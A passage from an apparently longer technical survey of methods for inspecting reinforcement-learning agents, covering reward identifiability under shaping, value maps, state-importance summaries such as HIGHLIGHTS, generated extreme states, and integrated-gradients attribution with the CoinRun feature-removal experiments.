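Every state must also be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two. The corridor meets this condition, but only because a step left from state 1 leaves the agent in place, which links states 1 and 2. If state 1 allowed only a step right, every step would go between an odd-numbered state and an even-numbered one, and no link would join the two groups. A potential of 1 in the even states and 0 in the odd ones would then add 0.9 to the reward for every step from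 an odd state and subtract 1 for every step from an even state. Since the extra reward depends only on the current state, g could absorb it, and the demonstrations would not reveal the mistake.

Later work revised this condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it overly restrictive and difficult to verify. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it can also be too weak, because AIRL fails to recover the reward in some environments that meet it. It instead requires that, under the expert's policy, only a constant potential equals its expected value at the next step in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an exact condition for identifying a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition is that no potential except a constant produces shaping that depends only on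 the current state. This rules out potentials such as the odd-and-even one.

Separating reward from shaping matters most when the environment changes. In an example from Fu and colleagues, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. The agent receives +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. Giving the reward one step earlier, with +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, would produce the same behaviour. But if the actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on this second reward still chooses a and ends up in B every time.

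"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports tests of whether learned rewards still work after the environment's transitions change. In randomly generated problems with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when g, the learned reward term, depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. After the transitions changed, the state-only reward still led to the best policy, while the other reward led to a policy only slightly better than random actions. In a maze where the route around a wall moved from the left side to the right, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

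In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its back legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward and less than −40 for the other methods with reported scores. The learned reward was therefore useful but not perfect. Requiring g to depend only on the state also lowered scores in tasks where nothing changed. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running body, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 without the restriction.

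### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

An inspector can try to remove the shaping after training instead of separating it during training. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) look for a simpler equivalent of a learned reward function. Their method needs only the reward function's output for any given step, so it works with any kind of network.

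The search first shapes the learned reward r with an adjustable potential Φ to give a new reward r'. The potential is a table in small environments and usually a neural network in larger ones. The inspector then chooses a measure of how complicated r' looks. The sparsity measure is the average size of the reward, ignoring its sign, and is low when most steps earn nothing. The smoothness measure is the average change in reward from one step to the next, and is low when the reward varies gradually. Each measure also has a logarithmic version, which penalises large rewards less heavily. Gradient descent lowers the chosen measure by making repeated small changes to Φ while r stays fixed. The inspector then plots the simplified reward or passes it to another tool, such as a saliency map. Jenner and Gleave suggest trying several measures and showing the user all the results, since no single measure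 captures everything that makes a reward easy to understand.

In the corridor, the choice of cost determines which reward ranks as simpler. The original reward is nonzero on one of the eight possible steps, and the sizes of its entries add up to 1. After shaping with the corridor's own values, four steps have nonzero rewards, but their sizes add up to only 0.59. The sparsity cost is therefore lower for the shaped reward, even though most people would find the original simpler. In a corridor with eight or more states before the goal, the penalties for wrong steps add up to more than 1, so the original has the lower cost. The number of nonzero entries is lower for the original at either length, but gradient descent can't minimise a count.

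*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) instead picks the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ only by shaping, and there is always exactly one. That reward is useful for comparing rewards, but it may not be the one the designer wrote. In the corridor, for example, the squares add up to 1 for the original reward and 0.09 for the version shaped with its own values.

Jenner and Gleave first tested their method on 10 × 10 grids where they knew the correct answer. In one task, the reward was 1 at a goal in the corner and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it with potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. Each time, the search recovered a reward close to the original. It also worked for a more complicated reward that favoured a diagonal path.

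Learned rewards gave much worse results. Jenner and Gleave trained reward functions for the same tasks with AIRL and from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Both methods used artificial data generated from the true reward. After simplification, the rewards learned from comparisons were still very noisy, though the goal was usually somewhat easier to see. The rewards learned with AIRL differed even more from the true reward. In Mountain Car, rewards learned from comparisons became significantly simpler but stayed noisy.

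Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, not a failure of their method. To test this, they disguised the true Mountain Car reward with shaping and ran the same search, which recovered simple rewards without such noise. This evidence is not conclusive, because the search recovered the original exactly for the two simplest potentials but only partly for the most complex one. Their conclusion is more secure on the grids, because with a table for the potential and the basic sparsity cost, the problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

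Even so, a real error in a reward does not always lead to bad behaviour. Shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, but many other changes to a reward preserve it in a particular environment. Jenner and Gleave point out that using these changes to simplify a reward might remove more of the noise, but the simplified reward might then imply different behaviour in other environments. They also warn that one reward can be easier to learn from than another with the same best policy, so an agent trained on the simplified reward might behave differently from one trained on the original. Müller and Kudenko's results show how large that difference can be.

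The search for a simpler reward also has to stay close to the learned reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that the rewards consistent with a set of demonstrations include a constant reward, which can't distinguish the demonstrated behaviour from anything worse. An inspector looking for the simplest reward consistent with an agent's behaviour could end up choosing this one. To avoid this, the paper chooses the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrations and a policy known to be bad.

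### What even unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each kind of data reveals about a reward when the data is unlimited and the transitions are known. The following table gives some of their results.

| What the inspector knows | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All Q-values of a policy | How reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action |
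| The action probabilities of an agent that acts somewhat randomly but favours better actions | The same, plus any potential-based shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The return of every possible path from a starting state | Shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps only |

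Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If a person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the options are, while a perfect judge's choices show only which one is better. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

Q-values also contain more information about the reward than state values do. State values determine only the average reward for the actions the policy takes in each state, which is why the blank map didn't show the goal. But when transitions are random, even exact Q-values don't fully determine the reward. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance. The reward might be 0 in both cases, or 100 for reaching A and −100 for reaching B. The average is 0 either way, so the Q-values are identical. If the action always leads to A after deployment, it earns nothing extra under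 the first reward and an extra 100 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, a reward function can fit the training Q-values perfectly and still have any average value in the new environment. This applies, for example, to an agent trained in a simulator that differs slightly from the real world. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the ambiguity disappears.

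*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results to continuous states and actions, and concludes that demonstrations do not determine potential-based shaping or the rewards for situations that never occur. *STARC* (2023) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) convert rewards to a standard form before comparing them. Two rewards have the same standard form only if any differences between them come from shaping or from how they divide reward among an action's outcomes.

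Observing agents pursue the same goal in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, because an alternative reward that fits the behaviour in one environment may not fit it in another. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) discuss an earlier guarantee for two experts who share a reward but face different transitions, which holds if the transitions differ in a specific way and the learner fully knows both experts' policies. They show that this difference isn't enough when the learner sees only demonstrations, and they provide an algorithm for learning from several experts, with its own guarantees.

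## Which states does the agent rate highest?

An inspector can find out which states a value network rates highly by feeding in states and comparing the outputs, without understanding the network's weights. Reward shaping still makes the values ambiguous, but an unexpectedly high or low value shows where to look more closely.

### Maps and traces

In a small world, the inspector can compute the value of every state and show it as a colour on a map. The corridor would get darker from state 1 to state 4 and turn pale at state 5. On a grid, the map shows which squares have high values and how far the effect of a pit spreads. But a state often includes more than the agent's position. If the agent can carry a key, every square has one value with the key and another without it, so the inspector needs two maps. With ten such objects, the inspector would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maps.

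For larger worlds, which need a different layout, the visual tool in *Why?* (2021) places states with similar features close together and shows each state's value as a shade of red. In games played from images, though, similar images can have very different values. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, surfacing with a diver refills the submarine's air supply and surfacing without one costs a life, but only a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver.

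Another method is to group states by the network's hidden activations, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) did for Space Invaders in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) built a tool for this in *Graying the black box*. They recorded 120,000 game states from a trained DQN, along with the 512 activations of its last hidden layer for each state. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to plot each state as a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar activations close together. The user can colour the points by predicted value or by a feature such as the number of lives, and click on a point to see the game screen. Anything that all the screens in a high-valued cluster have in common is a clue to what raises the network's value estimates.

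A t-SNE map preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so the distance between two clusters means little. Colouring the map also requires someone to choose features and extract them by hand. If nobody recorded the oxygen level, the colours can't show that a group of low-valued states has little oxygen left, although someone might notice it on the screens.

A value trace plots the network's predictions step by step through an episode. Mnih and colleagues published one for Pong, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. As the ball approaches, the Q-value of moving up stays high, but that of moving down falls to −0.9 because the agent would then miss the ball. After the agent hits the ball, the expected reward keeps rising until the ball reaches the opponent's edge, when the Q-values of all the actions reflect the coming reward of 1.

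The value in a trace can fall even when nothing has gone wrong. In the corridor, the value drops from 1 to 0 when the agent reaches the goal, but the TD error for that step is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the drop was expected. Stepping left from state 4 lowers the value by only 0.1, from 1 to 0.9, but this is a real setback because the TD error is 0 + 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. An inspector should therefore plot the TD error beside the value to distinguish setbacks from expected drops.

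*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit that records the value at every step, along with how fast it is changing, the TD error and several other measures. The study ran each of three agents 1,000 times. One agent had to destroy an enemy building in a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. It gave high values only to states where it had Banshees, aircraft that can fly over obstacles and that the building's defenders can't shoot down. These states are instrumental, because the agent has already received its reward for gaining the Banshees and the high values reflect what the Banshees make possible.

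The toolkit rescales each agent's values so that its lowest becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1. Sequeira and Gervasio report that an agent controlling a simulated one-legged robot had an average value above 0.5, while the other two agents had negative averages. They link this to the robot agent's better performance. The averages are weak evidence for that link, because one unusually low value would push an agent's other rescaled values toward 1.

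### A good state or an important choice

In the Pong trace, the value is highest when the agent can no longer affect the point. The agent's choice of action mattered earlier, when moving down would have lost the ball. The highest-valued states can therefore be mostly states in which the agent's actions no longer affect the outcome.

Suppose an agent has two actions. In one state their Q-values are 0.90 and 0.88, and in another they are 0.50 and 0.00. The first state is better, but a mistake there costs only 0.02. In the second state, a mistake costs everything the agent could still gain. A common measure of a state's importance captures this difference:

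I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in s. The first state has an importance of 0.02 and the second has an importance of 0.50, so ranking by importance reverses the ranking by value. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Clouse in 1996. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that important states are not necessarily states one should aim for.

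Another advantage of importance is that shaping doesn't change it. In the corridor, the importance of states 1 to 4 is 0.073, 0.154, 0.171 and 0.19 for all three agents, including the one whose value map is blank and the one whose map runs backwards. Each agent's most important choice is in state 4, next to the goal.

The measure has weaknesses too. It depends on the worst action, which a competent agent may never consider, and a state with many possible actions is more likely to include a terrible one. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead subtract the average Q-value from the largest. A variant described in *I Don't Think So* (2021) subtracts the second-largest. The choice of measure can matter a lot, as these two states with four actions each show:

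| Q-values | Largest − smallest | Largest − average | Largest − second-largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 (one fatal action) | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0, 0, 0 (one safe action) | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.9 |

If an agent has a policy but no Q-function, the inspector can look at how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Huang and colleagues count a state as critical if the policy strongly favours a few actions. This works only if training rewarded the agent for acting randomly where the choice matters little. Otherwise, in every state, the policy may pick one action almost every time, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable even with such training.

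### Showing the important states to people

Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so several research groups have used importance to choose what people should see. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes a program that runs an agent through 50 simulated games, computes the importance of each state, and keeps five clips of 40 states each. When a new state is more important than the least important clip, the program replaces that clip with one around the new state. Because the most important moments in a game are often alike, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar clip and replaces that clip if the new state is more important.

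Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had trained on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents with 400 and 2,000 training games.

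In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and 5.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clearly beat HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart. People chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident, so their confidence was a poor guide to how much they understood. Amir and Amir also warn that the program relies on the agent's own Q-values. A badly trained agent may have low importance scores for situations that a person would want to check.

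Huang and colleagues studied this problem by showing 72 people either a set of critical states from Pong or only the agent's win rate. Some sets contained a deliberate fault. People trusted the agent significantly less when it took a wrong action in one of the states. When an important state was missing, their trust did not fall significantly, although they tended to take control from the agent somewhat more often. This much weaker response to omissions is a serious limitation for safety inspections, because a missing state may be the only sign that the agent has failed to learn about a danger.

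Huang and colleagues' main study used two driving agents with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. The second agent had less training and failed in some simple traffic situations. For each agent, they took the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps, sorted them into ten groups and showed participants the most critical state from each group. Of the 60 participants, those who saw these states chose to take control from the second agent significantly more often than from the first. There was no significant difference among those who saw a minute of driving or a random selection of states. Trust ratings showed a similar pattern, but the results were not statistically significant.

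In both comparisons, the agents had the same reward and differed only in how long they had trained. The results show that seeing important states helps people judge competence, but not that it helps them recognise a wrong goal. An earlier study by Sequeira and Gervasio, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), comes closer to testing this because one of its agents had a badly chosen reward.

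The study used a version of the game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then jump across floating logs to reach a lilypad. The reward for reaching a lilypad was 5,000, and the penalty for most deaths was 200. For one agent, the penalty for dying in the river was 10,000. In 2,000 test games, this agent never died in the river because it never tried to cross it. It usually waited on the grass beside the river until a car hit it or time ran out.

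Sequeira and Gervasio made eleven kinds of video summary. Some showed local maxima, which are states valued at least as highly as any state that can come next. Others showed local minima, or rare situations, or moments when the agent's choice of action was hard to predict. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, each of whom saw six kinds of summary for all three agents in the study. No kind worked for every agent. Clips of only low-valued states made the best agent look worse than it was, and a mixture of all the kinds confused people.

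The agent that avoided water was the hardest to understand. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was the river. The study measured accuracy by comparing answers with the number of deaths in each area, so someone who correctly answered "river" would have scored badly, because the agent never died there. Still, the answers were spread over all the areas, so few people seem to have found the real problem. Participants also thought they were watching human players, and nobody asked them what the players were trying to achieve.

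*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) found that people understood agents' preferences significantly better when they saw clips together with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward by type than when they saw either alone. People may therefore need information about the reward alongside clips of important states to learn much about an agent's goal.

### Searching for extreme states

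An inspector can search for a state with an extreme predicted value instead of waiting for one to occur. One method is to start with a random image and keep adjusting its pixels to raise the predicted value. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the resulting images get extreme values from the network but look nothing like the game.

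They therefore trained a second network, a generator, to turn a list of 100 numbers into a game screen. They trained it on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to produce screens that matched the originals, especially in the areas that most affected the agent, and that led the agent to give the same output. The search then adjusts the 100 numbers instead of the pixels. It can look for states where even the worst action has a high Q-value, where even the best action has a low one, or where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. A penalty keeps the numbers close to those used in training.

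For each action in Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states where the agent gave that action a high Q-value. Many of the resulting screens for every action showed a submarine almost out of oxygen. Only moving up makes sense then, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air. When they watched it play, they found that it died mostly from suffocation.

They also trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed the road only when it was safe. When they searched for states the agent valued low, the generated images showed traffic lights, junctions and other cars, but no imminent collision with a person. They then changed the simulator so that pedestrians looked at their phones and walked into traffic, and the agent ran them over. The search had correctly pointed to a flaw, but only this test showed how the agent would behave. The search may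 have produced no collisions because the agent did not assign a low value to hitting a person, or because the generator could not produce images of collisions after training on frames that contained few or none.

A generated state may also be impossible to reach. In 73% of the screens that Rupprecht and colleagues generated, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest training frame. This showed that the screens were new, but the researchers did not test whether the game could produce them. A generator can combine an enemy, a score and an oxygen level that never occur together, and training does not ensure that the value network is accurate for such a combination. Searching for the highest value makes this worse because, like Q-learning, it favours overestimates.

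The generator can also lose important details. When the agent played from reconstructed screens instead of real ones, its score in Pong stayed at 14, but its score in Q*bert fell from 64 to 31. An inspector who finds an alarming state should try to recreate it in the real environment before drawing conclusions about the agent.

### States missing from the sample

Maps of activations, traces and clips all start from states that the agent visited, so they can miss a rare danger even after many episodes. A situation that occurs in one episode out of 10,000 has a 0.5% chance of appearing in 50 simulated games and a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000.

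Repeated runs may also differ little from each other. Sequeira and Gervasio recorded 1,000 Breakout runs for their toolkit, including one group of 70 and another of 63 in which every run had the same score and length as the rest of its group. In each group, the agent had repeated a single pattern of play.

A ranking of the states an agent visited cannot include situations that its environment never produces. In the first driving simulator, for example, pedestrians never stepped in front of a moving car. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes some methods that start the agent from other states, to prepare people for new conditions after deployment. These methods can reveal the missing cases, but only if someone thinks of the right starting states.

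## Which parts of a state raise or lower its value?

After finding a state with a surprising value, an inspector can look for the parts of the state responsible for it. A high value might come from a coin, the absence of enemies, or a patch of background that often appeared near rewards in training. Attribution methods divide a network's output among the parts of its input or the units of a hidden layer. Researchers often display the result as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that affect the output most.

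### Gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Researchers often multiply each gradient by its input, as they would multiply a weight by its feature in a weighted sum.

Gradients can miss an input that matters a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0. The value of a submarine's state might depend on oxygen in the same way, rising only until there is enough air for the trip. The gradient for oxygen would then be 0 when the tank is full, even though the value would be lower if the tank were empty.

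Occlusion hides part of the image and records how the output changes. Covering a region with a grey square adds new edges that the network may react to, so Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region instead. For a critic, the score of the location (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I'))²

where I is the current frame and I' is the same frame blurred around that location. They computed this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 frame. Because the formula squares the difference, the map shows how much a region matters but not whether it raises or lowers the value. To learn the sign, an inspector has to keep the difference as it was before squaring.

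Occlusion and multiplying gradients by inputs can both count the same contribution twice. Suppose V = k × c, where k is 1 if the agent has a key, c is 1 if a treasure chest is nearby, and each is 0 otherwise. With both present, the value is 1. Removing either one lowers it to 0, so occlusion assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2. Multiplying gradients by inputs gives the same result.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by comparing the input x with a baseline x', such as a black image. It averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The share of input i is

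(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂V(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

where α is the fraction of the way along the line. With neither key nor chest as the baseline, k and c both equal α along the line. The gradient for the key is c, which averages ½, so the key's share is ½. The chest also gets ½, and the two shares add up to the value of 1. This property is called completeness: the shares always sum to V(x) − V(x'), the change in output from the baseline. A program can only sample the line at a limited number of points, so in practice the sum is approximate. With α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, the key and the chest get 0.55 each.

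More than one reasonable division can add up to the correct total. If the path adds the key first and the chest second, the key gets 0, because there is no chest yet, and the chest gets 1. These shares also sum to 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep all the basic properties of integrated gradients except possibly symmetry, which requires equal shares for inputs with interchangeable roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets.

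The choice can make a large difference. If a state's value is the smaller of two supplies, and there is 1 unit of the first and 3 of the second, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first. Shapley values, which average over both orders of adding the supplies, give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

Reward shaping also makes attribution ambiguous. Integrated gradients is linear, so the shares for V − Φ are the shares for V minus the shares for Φ. If Φ is high near coins, a coin can get a negative share in a shaped agent and a positive share in an unshaped agent that behaves identically. An inspector who has Q-values can avoid this by attributing the difference between two actions' Q-values, because Φ cancels.

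### Coins and buzzsaws in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers applied integrated gradients to an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to collect a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The agent had no memory and received one 64 by 64 pixel image at each step, with its velocity shown in a corner. One network produced both the value and the action probabilities.

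The coin gave the only reward, and γ was 0.999. The value was therefore an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level, slightly reduced for delay. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

The team attributed the value to a hidden layer instead of to pixels. They chose the third of five convolutional layers because its features were the easiest to interpret. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and each filter's results form a channel. This layer had 32 channels. As the baseline, the team set all of the layer's activations to zero, which may not match any real game screen. The shares therefore explain the difference between the value and the network's output at that baseline.

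To make the results readable, the team grouped the channels using non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the attributions from a few thousand screens in a table with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel. Attributions can be negative, but the method doesn't allow negative numbers, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. The factorisation then approximated each row as a sum of a few fixed patterns, most of which consisted almost entirely of one channel. The team named each pattern by looking at the patches of screen where it was strongest, and found patterns for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

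Coins usually had positive attribution, while enemies and buzzsaws usually had negative attribution. There were exceptions, such as a buzzsaw with positive and negative attribution side by side. The team's best guess was that attribution can be split in strange ways between features that often occur together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Positive attribution to a coin doesn't show that the agent would go after a coin anywhere, and CoinRun agents can run past a coin that someone has moved.

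The team then looked for errors by finding steps whose outcomes differed most from the critic's predictions. In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Attribution showed that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. In another, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the network mistook the agent, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the misread agent accounted for most of the effect. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

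A value trace alone would have shown the same jumps but not their causes. However, attribution was less clear on unusual screens, which are often the ones an inspector most needs to understand. On the screen with the false buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative shares. Much of the attribution on unusual screens also often fell outside the named patterns.

### Removing a feature from the network

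The team tested its labels by editing the next layer's weights so that one pattern of channels no longer affected that layer. For a pattern v, they multiplied the weights by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
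|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, and no other kind of failure increased. The second edit was less precise because it also increased failures caused by enemies moving right. This may be partly because enemies can change direction.

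These results are stronger evidence than the saliency maps because the edit tested a prediction that could have been wrong. Someone looking at a saliency map already expects buzzsaws to matter, so they easily accept a bright buzzsaw as an explanation. If the feature had responded to buzzsaws without affecting the agent's choices, the failure rate would have stayed near 0.37% after the edit. If the edit had damaged the network in general, other failures would have increased too.

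But the team counted failed levels and didn't measure changes in predicted value. The value and the action probabilities come from the same network and separate only at its last layer, so the edit affected both. The edit showed that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws, but the attribution is still the only evidence that the feature lowered the predicted value.

The edit also only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaw failures rose to 32.20%. The edit raised failures by only about two fifths as much, and further edits raised them by about half as much before harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution had not identified. Similarly, an inspector who removes a feature behind a dangerous behaviour can't assume that the behaviour will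 stop.

### Does varied training make features readable?

The CoinRun team found interpretable features only in agents trained on many game levels. In an agent trained on just 100, the estimated value rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorised the number of steps left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of detail, such as whole objects, if its training varied enough at that level, and won't otherwise. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but uses only a few visual patterns, which fits the finding that the most readable features were those that located objects.

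To test the hypothesis, the team trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers rated eight features per agent by whether they consistently responded to the same objects and whether their attribution made sense. These are the averages for four of the seven numbers:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
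| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings were noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but the team admits they could have guessed from the smoothness of the value graphs. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. The team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

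Another problem is that the rating standard counted attribution to background objects as a sign that a feature was not interpretable. If an agent relies on the background, a feature that shows this may be accurate and useful to an inspector. The scores therefore partly measure whether agents use the objects people expect them to use.

Feature visualisation, which uses gradients to adjust a random image until it strongly activates a chosen unit, failed almost completely on the CoinRun network. It produces recognisable patterns for networks that classify photographs, but here it gave only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The team tried shifting the image between steps, penalising extreme colours and retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork, but none of these helped. They suspect that the network identifies objects from small arrangements of pixels, which works in the game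 but gives unpredictable results on other images.

Jucys and colleagues had more success with VPT, the Minecraft agent. Their method produced edges and simple textures for the first layer and more complex textures for the fifth. VPT first learned from 70,000 hours of human play in a much more varied game, so this result is consistent with the diversity hypothesis. But the two networks differ in many other ways, and an inspector still can't tell from a texture what the agent values.

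### Surprising cues in learned reward functions

Researchers can also apply attribution to a learned reward function, which scores single steps instead of predicting future reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that an agent's objective may be easier to understand than its policy, especially as agents become more capable. They trained networks to predict the true reward from examples of expert play. The networks learned some surprising rules, even though this task should be easier than learning from people's judgements, which are often noisy or biased.

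Michaud and colleagues first used a small grid with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent received a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. To compute this correctly, the network had to find the goal in the image from before the step and check whether the agent covered it afterwards. But the gradients showed that the network used almost only the image from after the step. The researchers therefore guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, since the agent hides the goal on reaching it.

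They confirmed this with handmade images. With no goal in the image, the network predicted a reward close to 1. With two goals, it predicted about 0 even when the agent had just reached one of them, and with many goals it predicted a large negative reward.

An agent trained on this reward in the two-goal environment still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The network's predictions were wrong, but they were slightly negative away from the goals and about 0 on them, so the agent was better off reaching a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go to that object.

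They also used the blurring method on two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most. Seaquest updates the displayed score as soon as the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late for this shortcut. When the researchers removed the score display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

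Again, noisier predictions didn't make the reward useless. Without the display, a Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746. The gap between the two agents was therefore smaller without the display, even though the display was the learned reward's most important cue.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that interpreting reward functions may require significantly different methods from interpreting policies. Standard attribution methods treat every change in output as equally important, even though multiplying all rewards by 100 leaves the best policy the same and a tiny change that reverses the order of the two best states can alter it substantially. Michaud and colleagues suggest building new methods on measures that compare rewards while ignoring shaping. They warn that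 until such methods exist, saliency maps could give engineers a false sense of security, because the maps can reveal problems but can't rule them out.

Saliency maps of value functions have the same weakness, since a feature that raises the value of every reachable state equally will look important without affecting the agent's choice.

### Are saliency maps explanations?

The strongest evidence for saliency maps comes from experiments in which researchers knew what information the agent was using. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's most likely action, then trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents had random pixels in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart from their play, but could clearly do so from their saliency maps in all three games tested.

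They also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents. Only 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, rising to 58.1% after they saw the same videos with saliency maps. A quarter still chose the agent that relied on the hints.

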